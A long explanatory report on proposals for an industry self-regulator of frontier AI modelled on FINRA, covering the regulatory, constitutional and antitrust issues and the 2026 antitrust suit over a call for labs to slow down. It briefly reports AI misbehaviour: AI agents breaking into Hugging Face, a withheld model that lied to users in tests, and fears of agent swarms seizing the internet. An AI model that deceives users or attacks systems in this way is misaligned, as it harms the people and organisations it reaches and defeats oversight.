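FINRA's powers built up over decades. In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress let stock exchanges govern themselves and gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reserve powers over them. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, who wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Brokers didn't have to join NASD, but staying out was expensive because Congress allowed members to deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another.

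In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the private regulators' rules and penalties, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for almost every firm that deals with the public. NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 and took its present name. The system now works like this:

1. A firm that wants to trade securities for the public registers with the SEC and, with few exceptions, must also join FINRA. Its brokers register and take exams.
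2. FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC then approves or rejects it, which can take up to 240 days if the rule is contested. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, as Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, explains.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect each firm on a schedule that depends on how risky they think it is. Members have to hand over records and answer questions.
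4. If the examiners find a violation, most firms settle. Otherwise a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry hear the case.
5. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it, and can bar an individual from the business.
6. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

The SEC also inspects FINRA and can punish it for failing to enforce its rules.

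A trade association could copy some of this without Congress. Its members could sign a contract that lets inspectors in, sets fines and sends disputes to an arbitrator. But a member that disliked the result could resign and keep selling its products, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA has to leave most of the brokerage business. FINRA relies on that even to collect fines. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that it had no authority to sue an expelled firm for an unpaid fine, so its main hold over a firm is the firm's wish to stay in business. Compulsory membership, rules with the force of law, the SEC's review and the appeal from the SEC to a court all depend on statute. So does FINRA's protection from antitrust suits, which under *Gordon* requires that the SEC both has the power to review FINRA's decisions and uses it.

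### The constitutional objections

Brokers have argued in several recent cases that parts of this system are unconstitutional. One argument relies on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress can't give government power to a private body unless public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA had tried to expel Alpine through an expedited procedure. The federal appeals court in Washington held, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits. As the Cato Institute explains, the judges were worried that expulsion could put the firm out of business.

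Congress faced the same objection after creating a private authority in 2020 to regulate horse racing. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down the law because the supervising agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks. Judges have since disagreed about whether the authority may enforce its rules itself.

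Another argument concerns FINRA's fines, which its panels impose without juries. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks to fine them for securities fraud. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) describes a case that another federal appeals court decided on 16 June, in which Eric Smith, the founder of a financial firm, claimed that FINRA had no power over him because he had never registered with it. He lost, but the judges raised doubts about whether such cases can go ahead without a jury. Corso's *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (2026) reports that a broker asked the Supreme Court in October to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines. The Court refuses most such requests, so it may not hear this one.

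A private AI regulator that could keep a model off the market would face stronger versions of both arguments, because a single decision could cost a company billions of dollars. Courts would expect a public agency to review such decisions before they took effect. The Cato Institute thinks this is a problem for the idea, because the reason to prefer a private regulator is its speed, and each layer of public review slows it down.

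Public review also helps under antitrust law, so real supervision eases both the constitutional and antitrust problems, though it makes the body slower. A purely voluntary body avoids the constitutional problem because it exercises no government power, but it has no special protection from antitrust law and can't stop a company from leaving.

### The federal plan, July to September 2026

Others had proposed a FINRA for AI before Hassabis. Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who writes on AI governance, did so in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. An earlier article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had recommended federally supervised self-regulation to address a collective action problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma in the first section.

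In his essay, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposed a standards body under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. Industry would provide most of the funding, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt.

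At first, developers would voluntarily submit their frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would test for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or getting around its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the early tests, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process proved reliable, a model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the United States.

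Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) put this power in its opening sentence, but Hassabis's essay gives it half a sentence and does not explain who would decide. A slowdown might be lawful if an agency supervised it under a clear statute. If a private body coordinated it alone, it would be the riskiest of the four kinds of agreement, because competitors would be limiting output through their own association.

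The proposal got an unusually friendly reception. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, attributed its appeal to a search for a middle option between free markets and top-down control.

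According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told reporters he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but said the plan needed a clear route to compulsory ones.

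Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body, in a story carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Wall Street firms worried about AI-assisted hacking would have joined the AI companies in setting the standards. The story did not establish who would pay for the regulator, what it would test, or what the SEC would do.

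All of those details came from anonymous sources. A White House official confirmed on the record only that the administration was considering several proposals. The plan made political sense in July because both Anthropic and OpenAI had complained about the government's improvised restrictions on their models in June, and a standing regulator would at least have had published procedures.

The SEC has supervised private regulators for longer than any other federal agency, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical knowledge and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would instead build the self-regulator's supervisor out of CAISI, which has the expertise but no legal powers.

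The White House reportedly drafted an executive order, but the plan then stalled. Two accounts give different reasons, both based on The Information's unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in a longer Chinese-language account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both may be true, since the executives' opposition could have reduced support inside the administration.

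According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Safety standards are much easier to justify under antitrust law than price-fixing, but after *Socony-Vacuum* the companies can't use the White House's request as a defence if someone sues them over those standards.

### What the companies are planning

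On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information reported the details, and nearly everything known about the body comes from that report, which cites unnamed sources. Stan notes that her publication had not independently verified the report.

The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As 李 summarises the report, SAFA would:

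- support outside testers who examine models before release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests of their own. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

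Zhu found that companies had often weakened their safety frameworks without clearly announcing it. The third task could make this harder. If SAFA fixed one meaning for a common promise, such as a promise to test a model before release, a company could no longer quietly change that meaning by editing its own document.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, to be chief executive. They had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. 李 reports that Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor, were also under discussion for the top posts. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR,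 and Paul Christiano. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration.

Choosing a Republican and a Democrat for the top jobs would help SAFA survive a change of government. Christiano knows the subject as well as anyone, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and also advises CAISI. FINRA would not count a person with a material business relationship with a member firm as an independent governor. SAFA may not need to be as strict about a scientific adviser, who doesn't vote, but it will need some rule of this kind because so many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

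It is also unsettled which developers SAFA would cover. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA itself would set. The reported plan gave SAFA no way to make Meta join, and Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety. Meta's view was that each company should answer for its own products.

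Smaller competitors had a different objection. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He accepted that AI needed rules, but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with the three companies, so it has its own reasons to complain. But *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* both began when an established producer used a standards process against a newcomer, and a body that three market leaders set up to certify auditors and define the frontier would have to guard against the same thing. A lawsuit in September had already accused leading developers of coordinating to slow down.

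SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. That day, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented a set of principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair and no longer running Google's AI work, as having called for international standards, but does not mention a new standards body. The companies still had some weeks before the earlier of their two reported target dates.

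The table compares SAFA, as reported, with the Forum and FINRA.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary, six companies | Undecided. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are organising it | Compulsory for almost all firms that trade securities for the public |
| Rule approval | Publishes guidance that members need not follow | Would set standards without government approval | Its board, then the SEC |
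| Inspection | None published | Outside auditors whom it certifies. Undecided whether it would also test models | Its own examiners, to whom members must give their records |
| Sanctions | None published | None set out | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals |
| Appeal | None published | None reported | An internal council, the SEC, then a federal court |
| Antitrust position | Ordinary liability, with lower damages for joint research that it notifies | Ordinary liability. It might qualify for the 2004 protection for standards bodies, but its member companies would not | Immune where the SEC has the power to review a decision and uses it |

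SAFA as reported is much more like the Forum than FINRA. Its main additions are common rules on incidents and a system of certified auditors. According to 李, the companies want a body with more power to enforce its standards than the Forum has, but Stan points out that nobody has said what those powers would be. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work was doubtful about the plan, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries about risk by creating a new organisation, without solving the problem.

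### How self-regulation has worked in other industries

FINRA's record is mixed. Brad Bennett, a former head of its enforcement department, has argued that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. In the terms of the first section, he is arguing that the expected penalty is smaller than the gain from breaking the rule.

Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which looked at FINRA's power to label a brokerage "restricted" to warn investors. In the first year, FINRA gave no firm the label, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG may judge brokerages harshly because it advises law firms that sue brokers, but the gap is still large.

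NASD had a worse failure in the 1990s. Dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many popular shares they almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at least a quarter of a dollar wide, at their customers' expense. Academics discovered the pattern from published prices in 1994. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police its dealers properly and had let them influence its decisions too much. The dealers later paid investors about $1 billion to settle an antitrust suit. NASD's members took advantage of their customers for years despite the statute, the compulsory membership and the SEC's supervision, though the SEC did at least have the power to force changes.

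Those changes gave people from outside the industry more influence on the board. FINRA now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (November 2026) reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority. The claim comes from a small website and needs checking against the SEC's records. If the report is right, FINRA, on which the AI companies' plans are modelled, is trying to give up its public majority, the feature its defenders mention most often.

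The electricity grid offers the clearest comparison of voluntary and compulsory rules, because the same organisation has run both. For decades the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and its predecessor published reliability standards that power companies were expected to follow but nobody could enforce. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of these standards. Congress made the standards compulsory in 2005, with fines and a federal supervisor.

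Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other operators, visit and grade each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the grades, but it shares them with the other companies' chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

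INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a damning report, and the company's two top executives soon left. Embarrassment in front of peers is evidently a real sanction, but it took action by a public regulator to make Peach Bottom's owner respond.

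Power companies in those years also had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor, whereas AI labs compete for the same customers. The labs do share the other condition that made INPO possible, because a disaster at one company would probably bring regulation on all of them. The Hugging Face break-in in July was a small example of this. INPO's methods, especially borrowed inspectors and private grades, might suit SAFA well, but AI labs in most of the world do not need a licence that a regulator could revoke.

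### Speed, expertise and independence

Supporters of a private regulator mostly argue that government is too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes this case from a conservative position, although the same newspaper had published a call to abolish FINRA a year earlier. The article argues that frontier AI develops faster than federal rule-making. Hassabis's quarterly test updates would be impossible if each one needed months of public comment.

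The companies themselves have been slower so far. According to Thomas, Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted the body running before the end of the year, but by early December the companies had apparently not opened it. The White House was to blame for some of the delay, since the companies spent part of the summer waiting for an executive order. But federal agencies finished their own framework for testing cyber capabilities in two months that summer.

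The argument from expertise is stronger. Thomas puts the pay of a first-rate AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies offer. CAISI's whole budget of about $15 million would pay for 15 such engineers, with nothing left for computers. He also sees an argument for a private board in recent constitutional law. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a government supervisor will always follow the party in power, but the president cannot remove the directors of a private non-profit. What happened to CAISI's leadership in 2026 makes this a serious argument.

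In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept that industry can supply most of the money and staff. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. They want to separate funding shared testing tools, deciding what counts as safe, and running the tests. Companies would pay for the tools but not for deciding what counts as safe. Bodies with a record of serving the public would run the tests, for example RAND for national security together with a civil liberties group. A company's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to let it help build the tests, but not to let it choose the pass mark.

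SAFA as reported would set standards and certify auditors, and might also test models, so it would combine several functions that the three writers want to separate. They doubt that a well-chosen board is enough to fix this, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time, which they call "composition drift".

Some of their other advice would not need a statute, and SAFA could follow it from the start:

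- Each company would promise money and access to its models for several years in the same contract, including models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.
- The body would agree on levels of secrecy before it found anything dangerous, with public ratings, confidential findings for the lab concerned and classified details for the government.
- It would certify a company's methods and continuous monitoring, not one model on one date.
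- Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats.

Thomas is more willing to keep the functions in one body, provided that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A candidate for an independent seat would need majorities among both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Companies would elect the industry governors together instead of appointing one each, which would make it harder for a single firm to push a rule that hurts its rivals. A levy on providers of computing power would fund the body, so no lab could threaten to withdraw funding.

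He also expects that a self-regulator left alone would write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop, because that is its best strategy. He proposes a supervisor that could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the self-regulator's response is inadequate. The supervisor, rather than the companies, would decide which developers count as frontier, starting with any developer that has a model trained using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Foreign firms would have to obey the rules but would get no vote. All of these arrangements would require legislation.

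The Cato Institute would divide the self-regulator further, into several specialised private bodies, each under the agency that already knows its subject. A body for cyber risks would answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set a common minimum. The private bodies could compete to devise better tests, but a federal agency would have to make or promptly review any decision that kept an AI model off the market. Cato admits that with competing evaluators, companies may look for the most lenient one, a problem that also arose with credit-rating agencies.

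As Kahn points out, none of these designs would cover a model that a foreign government built for its own use and never sold in the United States. They also do little about Chinese open models, which anyone can download. Thomas would let American businesses deploy such a model only after it passed a test, but accepts that determined individuals would get round this.

Thomas suggests a partial substitute until Congress acts. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would set up an early version of the self-regulator, with protection from antitrust suits. Once CAISI had approved the self-regulator's standards, federal agencies could limit their AI purchases to companies that followed them. This would give SAFA the legal protection and some of the commercial pressure that it lacks, without a new law. The plan needs the president's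 support, however, and by late September the White House had reportedly told the developers to settle the standards on their own.

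## The call to slow down together and the antitrust response, July to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking frontier developers to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which many sources still call xAI) agreed with him the same day. Three of the four companies were already planning SAFA, but competitors can discuss standards and auditors much more easily than the speed of development. Six days after the essay, four customers sued all four companies under antitrust law. An American court may have to decide whether AI developers can lawfully agree to slow down for safety.

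### The July statement and the September essay

Anthropic and OpenAI had disagreed in early June about who should set the pace of AI development. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or pause, and its research institute planned to work with others to make that possible. OpenAI had written a day earlier that democratic governments must decide the rules and that the pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

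In July, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they wrote that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone, and they asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes the labs themselves as the signatories. The difference could matter in court, since an employee who signs as a private person does not normally bind the employer. But in *Hydrolevel*, ASME was liable for the acts of two volunteers because they appeared to have its authority.

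Amodei's essay carried more weight because he runs one of the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also thought the Hugging Face break-in could have happened at any lab. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

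He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are worth studying, in his view, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not propose to stop training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
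2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step raises the antitrust problem because it combines a common standard with a limit on the main thing these companies compete on. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He thought regulation would set the pace most effectively because it would also bind unwilling companies. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start setting standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

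Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He was describing a way out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the phrase as evidence that competitors wanted to protect their positions from one another.

### How the other companies replied

| Executive | Public response | Specific promise |
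|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | To give independent evaluators employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right." Suggested that rival labs test one another's models before release | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed publicly on the same day | None reported |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Disagreed, arguing that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace | None |

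The three favourable replies were short. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and Miller says the three executives endorsed "variations" of it. Altman made only one firm promise, about the first step, which does not slow anyone down.

Altman also disagreed with Amodei about the law. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not think OpenAI had to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start giving people confidence in its safety. On 15 September his policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the talks seemed to concern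 cooperation on safety rather than a broader deal to slow or halt development. Lehane didn't think the talks needed an antitrust waiver, and if that description is accurate, he was probably right.

The most concrete result was a draft agreement between two companies. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding contract to test each other's commercially available models, with a guarantee that neither would keep the other's data. Like the tests of 2025, these would not cover unreleased models, which Musk's suggestion would include.

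Some critics questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. A slowdown that everyone joins keeps the companies in their current order, which benefits the leader. This doesn't explain why Musk, whose company was behind, agreed so readily. But a company that is behind may also welcome a slowdown as time to catch up if it expects to comply only loosely.

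The evaluators drew criticism too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it has received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, more than 13 times the annual budget of the US government's AI testers. An evaluator can be thorough under such a contract, but it risks losing a lot of money if it displeases the client.

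### The waiver and the official response

Amodei wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions "or at least enable" them. Officials could enable the talks without taking part by granting what he called "a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Miller understands the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

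A waiver that let labs discuss a limit but not adopt one together would leave each lab to decide alone whether to slow down. If they then slowed down at the same time, a plaintiff could use the talks as evidence of an agreement, unless the waiver made the talks inadmissible. Like agency guidance, a waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would not stop customers from suing.

The companies may also have asked for more than Amodei did. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public position that it needed no exemption, unless the companies disagreed or OpenAI was thinking only of cooperation that didn't involve slowing down.

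"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq. "Moat" is business slang for a barrier to competitors, and Fladgate explains that Ferguson worries a few leading companies would use coordination to entrench themselves. He had earlier criticised the Biden administration for leaving businesses without guidance on collaboration, so he may favour clearer rules even though he objects to an exemption.

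His predecessor, Lina Khan, disagrees with him on most political questions but reached a similar conclusion. She thought existing law could deal with dangerous or defective products and did not exempt AI. Stanley Woodward at the Justice Department was friendlier, but neither the meeting he offered nor the guidance he was considering would by itself allow labs to agree on a slower pace. Mondaq points out that even the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which Woodward had in mind, doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate on output, capabilities or release dates.

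Members of Congress and smaller technology companies also resisted the waiver because they feared it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. However, Asianet Newsable reports that the Banks–Schiff bill, which would protect some safety cooperation, had become part of an annual defence bill. Its only source for this is one unnamed person, and it mentions the sharing of information about threats but not the bill's clause on joint delays, which matters most for pacing.

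President Trump called warnings that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX", so the government was very unlikely to officially ask the labs to slow down that month.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Axios reported that the inquiry was about AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It therefore can't have started as a response to the September exchange, though the FTC could widen it. Neither the FTC nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an investigation of the coordination itself.

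### The class action

The four plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They filed their complaint on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent every paying subscriber to those services in the United States.

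In their complaint, the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July statement but date most of it to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and his three rivals replied. They allege that subscribers get less for their money if the leading developers agree to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. Press accounts of the complaint give no figure for this loss. If the plaintiffs won damages, the court would triple them. Antitrust law also allows a court to order the companies to stop coordinating.

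The plaintiffs object to a private understanding between companies, which they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if self-serving agreements between companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

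The companies had not responded publicly when the first reports appeared on 19 September. The court does not appear to have issued any significant ruling by early December, which is unsurprising because defendants who agree to accept a complaint without formal service get 60 days to answer it, and judges in large antitrust cases often allow longer. The first important decision will probably be on a motion to dismiss, in which the companies would argue that the plaintiffs have no case even if all their allegations are true.

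### Agreement or parallel conduct

A court would begin with *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision. The plaintiffs were also subscribers, to local telephone and internet services. They claimed that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct small newcomers. They had no direct evidence, so they pointed to the companies' similar behaviour and to a newspaper interview in which one chief executive said that entering a neighbour's territory might make a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right".

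The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two. It held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that similar behaviour is not enough if the companies had their own obvious reasons for it. Former monopolists could be expected to stay in their own territories without any agreement. The majority was also concerned about cost. If a weak case gets past this stage, the plaintiff is entitled to years of internal documents, and the expense can frighten a defendant into settling.

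The AI subscribers have more evidence. Amodei proposed in writing that competitors coordinate to limit the rate of progress. Three of them replied within hours, and each could see what the others had said. This resembles the common invitation in *Interstate Circuit*. The July statement adds evidence of a motive, because its signatories had explained that nobody would slow down alone. A company that slows anyway may therefore have received some assurance about its rivals. Three of the four defendants had also been talking privately for weeks.

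Some of the defendants also have financial ties. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a large investor in Anthropic, which gives it less reason to want its rival to lose. Alphabet recorded about $28.7 billion of unrealised AI-related gains in the first quarter of 2026, according to aicentral.

However, it is hard to say what the four companies agreed to do. An agreement to slow down would need at least a rough speed, or a rule about which models to delay and for how long, and nobody proposed either on 12 September. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and sharing an opinion about their industry does not make companies a cartel. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject internally for weeks, which suggests that it had reached its own conclusion. All the developers had just watched AI agents break into another company, and several had suffered similar incidents themselves, so each had an obvious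 reason to become more careful. Amodei's request for a waiver also implies that the difficult part of the coordination was still to come.

The federal appeals court that covers California has been fairly strict about such complaints, requiring plaintiffs to specify who agreed to what, with whom, where and when. The AI subscribers can answer most of this from public posts, but their case is weakest on what was agreed. Altman's promise on evaluators was the clearest in the exchange, but it matched something Anthropic had already done and doesn't restrict anyone's output. The slowdown would restrict output, but the executives endorsed it only in general terms.

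An airline case suggests how this could go. In 2008 Delta and its low-cost rival AirTran both introduced a fee for a passenger's first checked bag, shortly after AirTran's chief executive had told investors that he was ready to charge one but wanted Delta to go first. Passengers sued. In 2010 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss the case, so the airlines had to hand over their documents. In 2017 the same court ruled for the airlines before trial because the passengers still couldn't show an agreement. Public signals between executives had led to a lawsuit that took about eight years to defend.

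Unlike subscribers, the FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" under its own statute, and it has treated an invitation to collude as one even when nobody accepted. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a call how he would end a price war if his only rival cooperated. Under this theory, Amodei's essay alone could be a legal problem. He has a much better defence than Valassis had, because he was addressing the public and the government about a real danger, and he asked for legal permission. Ferguson has not suggested using the FTC's power in this way.

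### Whether subscribers lost anything

The plaintiffs must show that there was an agreement and that it hurt them. They sued six days after the essay, which left little time for anyone to receive a worse product. OpenAI paused some training in August, but that was after its own agents attacked Hugging Face and before the alleged agreement of 12 September.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to a model it had launched that month. The plaintiffs could now point to subscribers who expected the update and didn't get it. However, Fladgate reports that the model was good at lying to users in tests and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The plaintiffs say they want companies to withdraw their own defective products, as OpenAI did here.

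Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement delays a better model by three months, and that the model would have been worth an extra $4 a month to a subscriber. She loses $12. If the developer uses the three months to make the model more reliable, and that is worth $1 a month to her over the following year, she comes out even. If it is worth only 50 cents a month, she is $6 worse off, and trebling would make her claim $18. To set damages, a court would have to estimate how long the delay lasted, what the missing model was worth and what the delay improved, for a product that nobody outside the company has used.

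It would also have to do this for millions of people at once. A programmer who uses the model all day may lose much more than $12 from a delay, while someone who uses it to write birthday messages may not notice. Such differences make it harder to treat subscribers as one class. The companies could also invoke any clause in their subscription contracts that requires individual arbitration.

An injunction would be easier to obtain than damages, since the plaintiffs would need to show only that they face a threatened loss. The lawsuit is therefore a greater danger to future coordination than to the companies' finances. It may already be making lawyers more cautious about the next joint statement, although no evidence of that has emerged.

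### Whether safety counts in defence

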